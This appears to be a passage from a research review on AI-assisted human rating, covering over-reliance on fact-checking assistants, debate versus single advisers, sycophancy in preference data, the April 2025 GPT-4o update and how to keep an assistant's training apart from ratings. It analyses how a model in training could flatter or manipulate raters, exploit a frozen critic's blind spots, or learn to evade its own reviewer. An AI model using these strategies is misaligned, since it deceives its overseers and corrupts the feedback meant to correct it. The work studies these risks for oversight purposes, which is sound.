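Most of the model's critiques pointed out something the summary had left out. A rater reading the one-sided kidney briefing needs this kind of help. But Saunders and colleagues' labelers could check the original text to see whether an omission mattered. A moral question has no such text, so a critic could keep finding omissions, and ratings could keep falling, even if the answers were no worse.

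### Quotations without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, the Google DeepMind team that built the fact-checking assistant, tested which parts of the assistant's report help raters. They used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the team treated the majority label as correct.

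The AI alone judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Individual crowd workers were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. The AI checked each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was measured as the share of usable runs that agreed on a verdict. On the 280 sentences where this confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the workers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the workers' verdict for these 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

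Jain and colleagues then compared ten groups of about 72 people each to find the best way to help people with the 280 hard sentences. One group worked without assistance, and each of the others saw a different version of the AI's output, ranging from bare search results to a full report with quotations, reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score. One group saw two reports arguing for opposite verdicts, as in a one-round debate.

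Only one version clearly improved accuracy. It showed search results and selected quotations, but no reasoning or verdict.

| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

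(The 45% is a calculation from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy on these sentences.)

The reasoning and verdict helped raters a lot where the AI was right, more than quotations alone did, but where it was wrong they left raters well below their unassisted accuracy. The overall figure of 69.8% does not show this over-reliance. Raters who saw a verdict and a confidence score without reasoning also did significantly worse where the AI was wrong. The two opposing reports neither helped nor hurt, and Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored them because there was so much text.

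Raters over-relied on the assistant even though the instructions warned that it made mistakes and a label on its output warned that it could be misleading. In a separate test, offering to double the pay of raters who got at least 80% right did not reduce over-reliance either. Rushing does not seem to explain the over-reliance, since raters took longer over each sentence with every form of assistance than they did alone.

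The best form of assistance depends on how often the assistant is correct. If raters kept reacting as they did in the table, the report with reasoning and a verdict would beat quotations alone once the AI was correct about 74% of the time, and would beat no assistance at about 53%. A developer with an answer key can check whether an assistant meets these thresholds. Jain and colleagues mention that there may be no good way to get reference labels for moral reasoning, so a developer could not make this check for a kidney briefing.

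Quotations alone look safer in that situation, because they did no measurable harm when the AI was wrong. But Jain and colleagues' assistant had learned how to select quotations from the examples of careful fact-checkers. An assistant rewarded for approval could instead select quotations that are accurate but one-sided, like the facts in the kidney briefing.

### Practice, pay and effort

Jain and colleagues found that quotations were the best form of help, so they collected more ratings with quotations and took majority votes. The assisted raters judged 84.5% of the hard sentences correctly. Combining their judgments with the AI's verdicts on the remaining sentences gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% for the AI combined with unassisted raters.

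However, raters from earlier rounds could return for this one, so some of the gain may have come from practice. A further round with the same pool of raters supports this explanation. Their unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. When their judgments were combined with the AI's, accuracy was 90.3% if the raters had worked without assistance and 90.5% if they had seen quotations, a difference too small to count as a benefit. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which may have made the combined figures slightly too high.

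Practised raters also lost more accuracy by deferring to a misleading assistant, because they had become better at the task themselves. On the hard sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time alone and 70.0% with the full report and confidence score. The AI was right about only 60.5% of these sentences. Developers often use the same raters for long periods, so a short study with newcomers may overstate how much an assistant will help.

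Over-reliance also depends on how much work it takes to disagree. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check suggested figures for companies' greenhouse-gas emissions against tables from the companies' reports. People accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply the correct figure for any error they flagged. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect. The best predictor of performance was a person's attitude to AI, which the researchers had measured at least a week earlier. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while those who favoured automation relied on the suggestions too much.

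If a developer trained a model on such verdicts, wrong answers would earn more reward when they are tedious to correct. Moral ratings could have the same problem. A rater who agrees with the kidney briefing can grade it quickly, but explaining why its argument fails takes much more effort, especially if she has to do it in writing.

### One adviser or two

A fact-checker's task is to find the right verdict, so over-reliance on it is a side effect. A model that defends its own answer is closer to the single adviser in a consultancy. Rahman and colleagues compared consultancy with debate, using claims about COVID-19. Half of the 68 participants held mainstream views about the disease and half held sceptical ones. In each session, a participant judged whether a claim was true, spent three rounds with either one GPT-4o adviser (consultancy) or two that took opposite sides (debate), and then judged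 the claim again. Participants could ask questions, and the advisers cited sources. In consultancy, the adviser argued for the right answer about half the time.

Debate raised participants' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, accuracy changed little, from 61.4% to 60.0%, even though the adviser changed many participants' minds. Participants who started with the wrong answer switched 74.7% of the time when the adviser argued for the right one, and those who started with the right answer switched 50.7% of the time when the adviser argued for the wrong one.

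The truth was therefore easier to argue for, as Irving and colleagues had hoped when they proposed debate. This advantage did not improve judgments overall, because more participants had started with the right answer than with the wrong one, so more could be misled than corrected. In Rahman and colleagues' results, when the adviser contradicted participants, 62 judgments changed from wrong to right and 71 changed from right to wrong.

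The same counts show what would happen if the adviser were a model in training that argued for its own answer, and the rater accepted that answer whenever her verdict agreed with it.

| The adviser's answer | Accepted before the argument | Accepted after the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 62% | 84% |
| Wrong | 39% | 63% |

The argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers by more than 20 points. The second row is the false-positive rate. The difference between the rows, which is the trainee's incentive to be right, fell from 23 points to 21. Arguing would have earned the trainee a much higher average reward without strengthening that incentive.

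Debate did better by this measure. With one randomly chosen debater representing the trainee, the same difference grew from about 26 points to 40.

Even among participants with mainstream views on the subject, about 60% of those who started with the right answer abandoned it after an adviser argued against it. Rahman and colleagues had two models classify the advisers' tactics. The most common was presenting conflicting evidence, which advisers arguing for the wrong answer used almost as often as those arguing for the right one. Appeals to empathy and attempts to build rapport were rare, so a reviewer looking for emotional pressure would not have caught the misleading advisers.

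*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a similar comparison using a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.5, and 507 human judgments. The questions were about ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules. Each participant saw only one debate or consultancy, so nobody could learn from earlier sessions.

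Among the 92 people who read a debate on the question they had to answer, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, as 19 switched from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. Of the 80 people who talked to a single adviser, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. More people changed their answer after talking to a single adviser (43%) than after reading a debate (25%), but the changes after a debate were much more likely to be improvements.

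People's confidence did not reflect this difference. With a single adviser, it rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. After a debate, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68. A developer who compared the two formats by asking raters how sure they were would have favored the single adviser, even though it was less informative.

Debate improved accuracy, but the gain should be interpreted with some caution. The people who read debates started with more wrong answers than those who talked to a single adviser, so they had more to correct. A final accuracy of 57.6% among 92 people is not clearly better than guessing between two options. Participants who began with a mistaken view of the general topic improved from 20% to 44% accuracy, so most were still wrong after the debate.

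Another group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered beforehand. The researchers suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Groups of raters

If some raters are misled and others corrected, a vote may bring out the better answer. The researchers tested this by sorting verdicts they had already collected into 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate but had not voted together. The majority was right in 31 groups before the debate and 45 after it. Giving more weight to confident members raised these figures to 33 (45.8%) and 47 (65.3%).

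Weighted voting was the most accurate format with human judges, but only two more groups were correct under it than under an ordinary majority vote, both before and after the debate. Most of the benefit came from voting itself. Groups improved more than their individual members (19 percentage points versus about 13) because a majority can be right even when one member is wrong.

In another part of the study, small groups read a debate and then discussed it in a chat room for three to ten minutes. Like a single adviser, discussion made people more confident but not more accurate. Their confidence rose from 66 to 71, while their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

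Confidence was more informative directly after a debate, before any discussion. Of the pooled verdicts that people gave at that point, 61.3% were right, compared with 74.0% of those with a confidence of at least 75.

Panels of AI judges gained less from working together. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion reduced their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Discussion improved accuracy significantly only in panels of seven that mixed models and personas. This suggests that judges with the same weaknesses cannot correct one another. Human raters from similar backgrounds might also fail to correct one another.

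A vote helps when more people move towards the right answer than away from it. On the kidney question, where there may be no single right answer, a vote would show which view most raters held after hearing the arguments. If an assistant had shifted all their views in the same direction, the result would still include that shift.

### Moral verdicts

There is much less experimental evidence on moral judgment, but one study used choices very like the hospital case. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, a poster from Duke University, Chan, Doyle and colleagues asked participants 14 questions and then gave them a random assessment of their morality, made to look like an AI's. Participants then chose between two potential kidney recipients in each of 20 pairs.

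Participants who were told, supposedly by an AI, that they would care more about life expectancy favoured patients with a higher life expectancy. The assessments had a stronger effect when the researchers attributed them to "expert psychologists". The poster doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the effects, so it supports only a conclusion about the direction of the effects. Some participants may also have done what they thought the researchers expected.

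The false assessment contained no facts about transplants and no argument about who should get a kidney, so it could not have helped anyone recognise a bad answer. Any real shift it caused is therefore manipulation. It also appears to have changed how much weight people gave to life expectancy rather than what they believed about the patients, so Lang and Forré's correction for mistaken beliefs would miss this change.

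An assistant could have a similar effect with one remark, such as telling the rater that she seems to care about years of life gained. A fact-checker would find no false medical or legal claim in that remark. The assistant would only need a plausible description of the rater that favours the trainee's answer, not skill at argument.

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) tested how advice written by ChatGPT affects people's judgments about the trolley problem, which asks whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT had argued for the sacrifice on some occasions and against it on others, and each participant read one of these answers. Participants' judgments tended to follow the advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Most said they would have made the same judgment without it, so they underestimated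 its influence.

This early study used a much weaker model than current ones. Because the advice supported opposing answers, the experiment could detect influence without anyone deciding which answer was right. The same design would work for assisted moral ratings. A developer could give similar groups of raters briefings for either "yes" or "no" on the kidney question and measure how far their grades differ. This would show how much the briefings influence raters, but not how much of that influence comes from learning something relevant.

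Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Donating to charity differs from grading a moral argument, and a canvasser openly asks for a donation, whereas a rater may take an AI's briefing as neutral help. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that experience or skill at arguing will protect raters from persuasion.

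People often fail to notice how much an assistant has influenced them. Participants in the trolley study underestimated its influence, and warnings did not stop over-reliance among Jain and colleagues' raters. How long such influence lasts is less clear. In the debate and consultancy experiments, participants gave a new verdict straight after the conversation. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the reduction was still present two months later. Moral views might behave differently, because those beliefs were factual and the AI was arguing against false ones.

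A brief effect is enough to distort training, because the rater grades immediately after reading the briefing. If the effect lasted, it would also influence her later unassisted grades, so a developer could not use them as an independent check on the assistant.

### Assistants that had not been rewarded by these raters

None of the assistants in these studies was rewarded based on the participants' verdicts. The experiments therefore measure how much an assistant can influence people before training gives it an incentive to do so.

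Two of the assistants had nevertheless learned something about what raters like. Saunders and colleagues' model learned from the same pool of labelers that it later assisted. It also predicted which critiques they would find helpful, and the interface showed those first. Jain and colleagues used a second model to choose which version of a report participants saw. They trained it on preferences from a different group of raters, but it still favoured reports that people liked. Neither team trained its system on whether the help raised or lowered the final rating.

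Training on that rating could make an assistant much more persuasive. In Wei and colleagues' courtroom experiment, training almost doubled the smaller prosecutor's effect on a sceptical juror, though a model played the juror. The increase would matter less if true answers became persuasive faster than false ones. Rahman and colleagues' adviser had an advantage when it argued for the truth, but when a model in training argues for its own answer, its reward does nothing to preserve that advantage. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment suggests that the advantage could shrink, since people approved many more of the wrong programs after the model was trained.

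## Sycophancy and persuasion in preference data and deployed assistants

Deployed chatbots have learned from the ratings of very large numbers of people, and some of those ratings are public. Most research on these chatbots and their ratings is about sycophancy, while the worry about assisted rating is persuasion. Simple arithmetic shows how closely the two are related and how far evidence about one can be used as evidence about the other.

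### Two routes to the same rating

Place answers to the kidney question on a scale from 0 (age should count for nothing) to 10 (age should decide who gets the organ). Suppose a rater's grade falls by one point for each point of distance between the answer and her own view after she has read the message:

rating = 10 − |answer − view after reading|

Suppose she starts at 3 and would settle at 7 if she knew the relevant facts and had heard the best arguments from every side.

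| What the trainee does | Answer | Her view after reading | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatters her | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Manipulates her | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Informs her honestly | 7 | 7 | 10 |

An assistant can tailor its answer to what the rater already believes (sycophancy), convince the rater that its answer is right (persuasion), or answer honestly. All three strategies earn the same full reward, so the reward doesn't favour honesty.

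On a moral question, people may not agree that 7 is the well-informed view, or that there is only one such view. Flattery is still detectable, because the assistant's answer changes whenever the rater's starting view does. Telling honest informing from manipulation is harder. Without an agreed well-informed view, positions on the scale can't distinguish the two, so one has to look at how the assistant persuades the rater, such as whether its message left out the age-discrimination statutes.

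### What decides which route training favours

A message seldom brings a rater all the way to the answer. Let k be the share of the distance that it moves her, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (full agreement). Then

rating = 10 − (1 − k) × |answer − starting view|

If k is 0.5, an answer of 7 earns 8 and an answer of 9 earns 7, but flattery still earns 10. An honest case may be easier to make, as it was for Rahman and colleagues' advisers. If k is 0.8 for the honest message and 0.5 for the manipulative one, the honest message earns 9.2 and the manipulative one earns 7, but flattery still earns more than either. The advantage of arguing for the truth therefore protects against manipulation, but not against flattery from a trainee that can predict what the rater wants to hear.

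The result changes if the trainee can't tell what view each rater holds. Suppose half the raters start at 3 and half at 9. Any answer between 3 and 9 is then 3 points away from the raters on average, so it earns an average of 7 if messages have no effect, 8.5 if k is 0.5 and 10 if k is 1. Since every answer in that range earns the same average, the trainee can raise its rating only by influencing the raters more. A trainee that can identify each rater's view already gets 10 by flattery and gains nothing from a larger k.

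Between these extremes, a trainee can flatter the majority. If four in five raters start at 3, answering 3 to everyone earns 8.8 on average without any persuasion. (This resembles the pandering in Hörner and Onuchic's theory.)

Firmly held views limit k, so flattery works best on a rater who will not change their mind, and the incentive to persuade is stronger when the rater is undecided.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, gave 14 models a profile of the user directly before the user's message. Inappropriate agreement, meaning agreement with claims that called for correction or qualification, rose by about 7 percentage points. In human preference data, they also found a stronger preference for replies that validated the user in conversations where the user seemed closed to disagreement.

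Chatbot users often explain their side of a dispute before rating the reply, so their view is in the prompt. Paid raters usually grade answers to someone else's question without stating their own opinion, so a model assisting them has less opportunity to flatter, and more to persuade, than it would in ordinary chat. Training on assisted ratings could therefore produce mostly persuasion even if chatbots are mostly sycophantic.

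### Preference data that favour agreement

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an influential early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from the company's public preference data and had GPT-4 describe how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features. They then estimated how each feature affected which reply people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also tended to prefer truthful replies.

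They also tested how often people and a preference model (a reward model trained on comparisons) favor convincing falsehoods over corrections. For each of 266 misconceptions, they selected the highest-scoring of 4,096 replies that agreed with the mistaken user. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored these replies above a bare correction 95% of the time. It scored them above a correction that also explained the error much less often, but still did so 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers usually chose the explained correction, but did so less often as the misconceptions got harder.

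This test is closer to persuasion than its title suggests. The crowdworkers judged replies to other people's misconceptions and had no internet access. A reply that flattered the user had to convince a third person, who was in the same position as a rater in assisted rating. But the workers' choices don't show whether they already shared the misconception or picked it up from the reply.

A small preference in the data can have a larger effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Let p be the share of a model's answers that agree with the user's false belief before training, and β the strength of the training. For weak training,

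change in p ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × (mean reward for agreeing − mean reward for correcting)

A model comes to agree more often if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. As with the one-sided briefing, a rare habit grows slowly, because p × (1 − p) is then small. If β is 1 and every agreeing answer scores exactly one point more than every correcting answer, the exact version of the formula gives a rise from 20% agreement to 40%, but a model that starts at 1% stays below 3%.

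Shapira and colleagues prove the general result for any behaviour that can be measured in a response, so it also applies to persuasion, with p as the share of messages that change the rater's view. Researchers can identify agreement from a transcript, but to measure a change of view they need to know what the rater thought beforehand, which preference datasets seldom record. This is probably one reason there are many measurements of sycophancy but few of persuasion.

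The preference for agreement looks less general in newer data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model to judge conversations from three public datasets on whether the user's claim was valid and how far each reply endorsed it. The margins below are the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more validating reply, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less validating one.

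| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Contested moral claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

The moral columns include claims about personal relationships. Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets. Much of the preference for validation also came from valid claims, where agreement is the right response.

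The moral columns matter most here. "The hospital may prefer the younger patient" would probably count as a contested claim, and Arena users and Anthropic's crowdworkers leaned clearly towards agreement on such claims. This preference is nearly absent in Community Alignment, which suggests that it depends on who the raters are and what the developer asks them to do. But the datasets also differ in their questions and in how the replies were produced, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the raters. Agreeing with a contested claim also isn't necessarily a mistake.

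### Sycophancy before preference training

Ratings may not be the main source of sycophancy in finished models. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training: pre-training on general text, supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and preference training. On three sycophancy tests, the fine-tuned models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average.

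On the test of personal and moral dilemmas, scores rose from 41–53% after pre-training to 75–84% after fine-tuning. They changed by at most four points during preference training.

This is good evidence that preference training doesn't cause most sycophancy, at least in these models. Ratings may still have had an earlier influence, because example answers can come from other models, which may have learned from ratings. The three tests also don't show whether preference training makes a model more persuasive, since they measured only how a model responds to the user's views.

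Some tests may also confuse two changes in the model. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that how often a model gives up its answer under pressure depends both on how far the user's claim moves it and on how firmly it held the answer. The paper argues that the later stages of training mostly change how firmly the model holds its answer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

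The best-documented case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thought the user ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter OpenAI account, attributed the problem to too much focus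 on short-term feedback.

User approval also helped the update pass review. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response. A developer who uses approval both to train a model and to evaluate it is likely to miss this kind of failure.

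The case suggests that ratings from real users can shift a major product towards sycophancy within one update. It doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish a comparison that left the ratings out. OpenAI's accounts also include no measurement of users' opinions. Fuelling someone's anger would be persuasion if the model made a mildly annoyed person furious, but not if it only agreed with someone who was already furious.

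### Flattery that also changes minds

Experiments on personal disputes show that one reply can be both sycophantic and persuasive. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how often 11 models took the user's side, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

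They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In the first, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a reply that affirmed their behaviour or one that matched the human consensus that they were in the wrong. In the second, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. People who received sycophantic replies rated themselves more in the right, by about two points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and one point in the second. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, and they rated the replies about 9% higher in quality.

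On the kidney question's scale, the sycophantic reply starts near the rater's view and pushes it further in the same direction. A rater at 3 might read an answer of 2 and end up at 2. The trainee then gets a high rating both because its answer was close to her original view and because it moved her view to match. A researcher who saw only the answer would call it flattery.

The mechanism may also resemble the one-sided kidney briefing. Cheng and colleagues found, in an exploratory analysis, that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or consider their perspective. Participants still judged the sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots equally objective, according to Live Science's *AI for breakup texts?*, a report on the version of the study published in *Science* in 2026.

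The forum's verdict is a consensus that isn't necessarily correct, and the researchers note that their human responses probably reflect American norms. A different design needs no reference verdict because it gives a model the same conflict twice, told once by each party. Models sided with whoever was asking in 48% of cases, according to the summary in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. A developer could test a trainee this way on the kidney question, presenting it once as the younger patient's request and once as the older patient's.

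That result comes from ELEPHANT, a set of tests for social sycophancy, which it defines as excessive protection of a person's self-image. Its other measures are more disputed. They count a reply as more sycophantic if it acknowledges the user's feelings or gives advice indirectly, and *FIGS* (2026), which presents a rival test, argues that this penalises warmth. Replies written for *FIGS* to be deliberately cold passed ELEPHANT's measures, but most of them failed the *FIGS* check for appropriate validation.

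*ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected replies to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets. It reports that the preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but that the two groups did not differ in how often they accepted the user's framing of the problem. People may therefore have been rewarding kindness more than agreement.

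Test results may not apply to the product people use. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares consumer apps with the programming interfaces researchers usually test, and reports that sycophancy differs between them.

### Ratings from people whose beliefs changed

The closest record of persuasion in deployed use comes from conversations with Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a model to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The study looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions, and for signs that they had.

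Conversations in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average where users appeared to have acted against their own values or made a moral judgment that was not really theirs. The researchers attribute the difference to how they detected these cases. The signs of a distorted action or moral judgment often included regret, whereas users who had adopted a false belief mostly still held it. This is to be expected, because raters can mark a model down only for influence they have noticed.

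The finding also shows why value changes are hard to study, since a user who adopts the model's moral view and never regrets it leaves no sign of the change in the transcript. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, the researchers found no confirmed case of a distorted moral judgment, but they warn that this isn't evidence that none occurred. They did find users who repeatedly asked for moral verdicts on people in their lives and accepted the answers without argument.

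These findings support only limited conclusions about training. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more accurate reply. Invented information was rare, and the most common way of distorting beliefs was to validate what users already suspected, which means much of this persuasion began as sycophancy. Severe cases were also rare, and severe distortion of beliefs occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

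The researchers also checked whether a preference model would reward disempowering replies. For each of 360 prompts designed to invite them, they generated 32 replies and selected those that a standard Anthropic preference model scored highest. This barely changed the rate of disempowering replies. Raw user ratings seemed to favour these replies more than the preference model did. Developers combine user approval with other signals, some of which can push towards agreement without any human rater. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against an AI judge, grading instructions that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness produced about 3 points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that played them down.

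*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) describes voice conversations in which an AI either argued for a position or stayed neutral. Sycophantic behaviour increased people's sense that the AI shared their views, and did so more when the AI was arguing for a position. Flattery may thus make an argument feel less like opposition. How persuasive people thought the AI was did not match how much their opinions changed, so asking people how persuasive an AI was can't replace measuring their views.

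### Whether less sycophancy could mean more persuasion

If flattery and persuasion can both earn a high rating, penalizing one strengthens the incentive to use the other. Suppose a developer takes four points off any answer that repeats the rater's starting view. In the kidney example, the rating for flattery then drops from 10 to 6. If k is 0.5, an answer of 7 still earns 8 and an answer of 9 earns 7, so both now beat flattery, and a more influential message would raise either rating further. The honest answer, 7, earns more than 9 because it is closer to the rater's starting view. A trainee that is especially good at arguing for 9 could earn more with that answer instead.

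Existing remedies mostly target the relation between the user's stated view and the answer. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement that is just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising during training. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) adds a user's wrong opinion to a question and trains the model to answer as if the opinion were not there. Neither remedy removes the reward for changing the rater's mind. Combining consistency training with ratings could strengthen that incentive, because a model that gives every rater the same answer can raise its ratings only by improving the answer or by persuading raters that it is right.

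Measures that reduce sycophancy can also make a model more stubborn. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When a more credible source made the same suggestion, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. The same pattern appeared across other models and with several remedies for sycophancy. An assistant that won't revise a wrong answer has more reason to defend it.

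Simply telling a model not to be sycophantic is unreliable too. In tests that included moral judgments, *SWAY* (2026) found that this instruction made a Llama model agree with users more and made two Claude models disagree with them more.

No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether reducing sycophancy increases persuasion, and the nearest evidence is mixed. When Williams and colleagues filtered out false reports of successful bookings, their chatbot learned to talk simulated users out of booking. Instead of telling users what they wanted to hear, it changed what they wanted. But Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that adding a request for truthful answers to the preference model's input made it select truthful replies to misconceptions more often. They didn't train a model on the altered scores, so no model had a chance to adapt to them.

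A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on ratings from the same group of people, with only one copy able to see the raters' opinions. The raters would give their position on the scale before and after each message. If the copy that couldn't see their opinions moved them further, reducing sycophancy would have increased persuasion. To find out whether the extra persuasion was manipulation, the researchers could have the models argue in some messages for answers the researchers knew to be wrong, and check whether persuasion had increased as much for those messages as for the rest.

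## Separating the assistant's training from the ratings

Ratings can teach an assistant to persuade raters only if they influence it, so a developer can try to prevent that influence. The options range from giving the assistant its own instructions to using another company's model, but none of them prevents it completely. Ratings can influence an assistant through shared weights, the developer's choice of assistant, or later training data. Even an assistant that ratings have never influenced can fail the rater by making the same mistakes as the trainee.

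### What each separation cuts off

| Separation | What it blocks | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Different instructions, shared weights | Almost nothing | Every change that ratings make to the trainee |
| Separate weights, same reward | Habits passing directly from trainee to assistant | The assistant's own reward for high grades |
| Frozen assistant | Any reward while the trainee is learning | Earlier training, the developer's choice of assistant, and the trainee's adaptation to it |
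| Assistant trained on a different reward | Reward from the rater's grades | Flaws in the other reward, and the developer's choice of assistant |
| Assistant from another developer | Shared weights and private rating data | The other developer's ratings, and errors that models have in common |

If one model plays both roles under different instructions, training the trainee also changes the assistant, even if the developer never rewards a briefing. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that OpenAI's coding system Codex uses the same underlying model to write code and review it, and that they watch for signs that the model is learning to get around its own checks. They have no direct measure of this, so they compare how programmers respond to the reviewer's comments on Codex's code and on human code. Programmers changed the code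 after 46% of comments on Codex's work and 53% on human work. OpenAI considers the reviewer similarly effective on both. The gap could mean that the reviewer is slightly worse at judging its own model's code, or only that people treat comments on that code differently.

Separate weights stop habits from passing directly from one model to the other. But if both models are rewarded for high grades, the assistant can develop the same habits by itself, and the two can learn to cooperate. Suppose the trainee starts writing "on balance" in weakly supported answers, and the assistant happens to write more warmly about answers that contain this phrase. If grades rise, training strengthens both habits. Rewarding a critic for low grades prevents this cooperation, but gives the critic an incentive to mislead the rater into grading too low.

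A frozen assistant can't learn to please this rater, but it also can't adapt when the trainee changes. To let it adapt, a developer could regularly retrain it on a reward that doesn't use the rater's grades, such as one for finding false claims in the trainee's latest answers.

Another developer's model shares no weights with the trainee and has not learned from the trainee's raters. But it has probably learned from other people's ratings, and those people may like the same things as the trainee's raters. A developer knows what it rewarded in its own assistant, but seldom knows what another company rewarded, so the last option in the table is not always safer than the one before it.

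### What a trainee learns about a frozen assistant

A trainee can raise its grades by making the mistakes that a frozen assistant overlooks. Suppose half of the trainee's flawed answers about the kidney make a false medical claim and the other half omit a legal point. The assistant flags 80% of the false claims but only 20% of the omissions, and the rater rejects the answers it flags and approves the rest. At first she approves half of the flawed answers. The reward favours omissions, because she approves those answers four times as often. If the trainee ends up making only that mistake, she approves 80% of its flawed answers.

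The assistant has not changed, so a developer who tested it again on the original answers would still find that it catches half the flaws. Only a test on the trainee's current answers would show the decline. This may partly explain why frozen critics did no better than no critic in the preliminary runs of Kenton and colleagues.

Using several frozen assistants would help if each overlooked different things. Changing the assistant from time to time would also help under the same condition, because the trainee would have to adapt again.

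### Choosing an assistant by its ratings

A developer can bring back the incentive without training the assistant. Suppose it tries ten frozen assistants and keeps the one whose briefings lead to the highest grades. If the assistants' effects on grades follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of the ten should raise grades by about 0.8 points more than the average assistant. Some of that may come from better information and some from persuasion, and the developer can't tell from the grades how much came from each. If the developer builds the next ten candidates from the winner and repeats the choice, it is training the assistant slowly and by hand. Choosing the assistant that lowers grades most would favour harsh critics in the same way.

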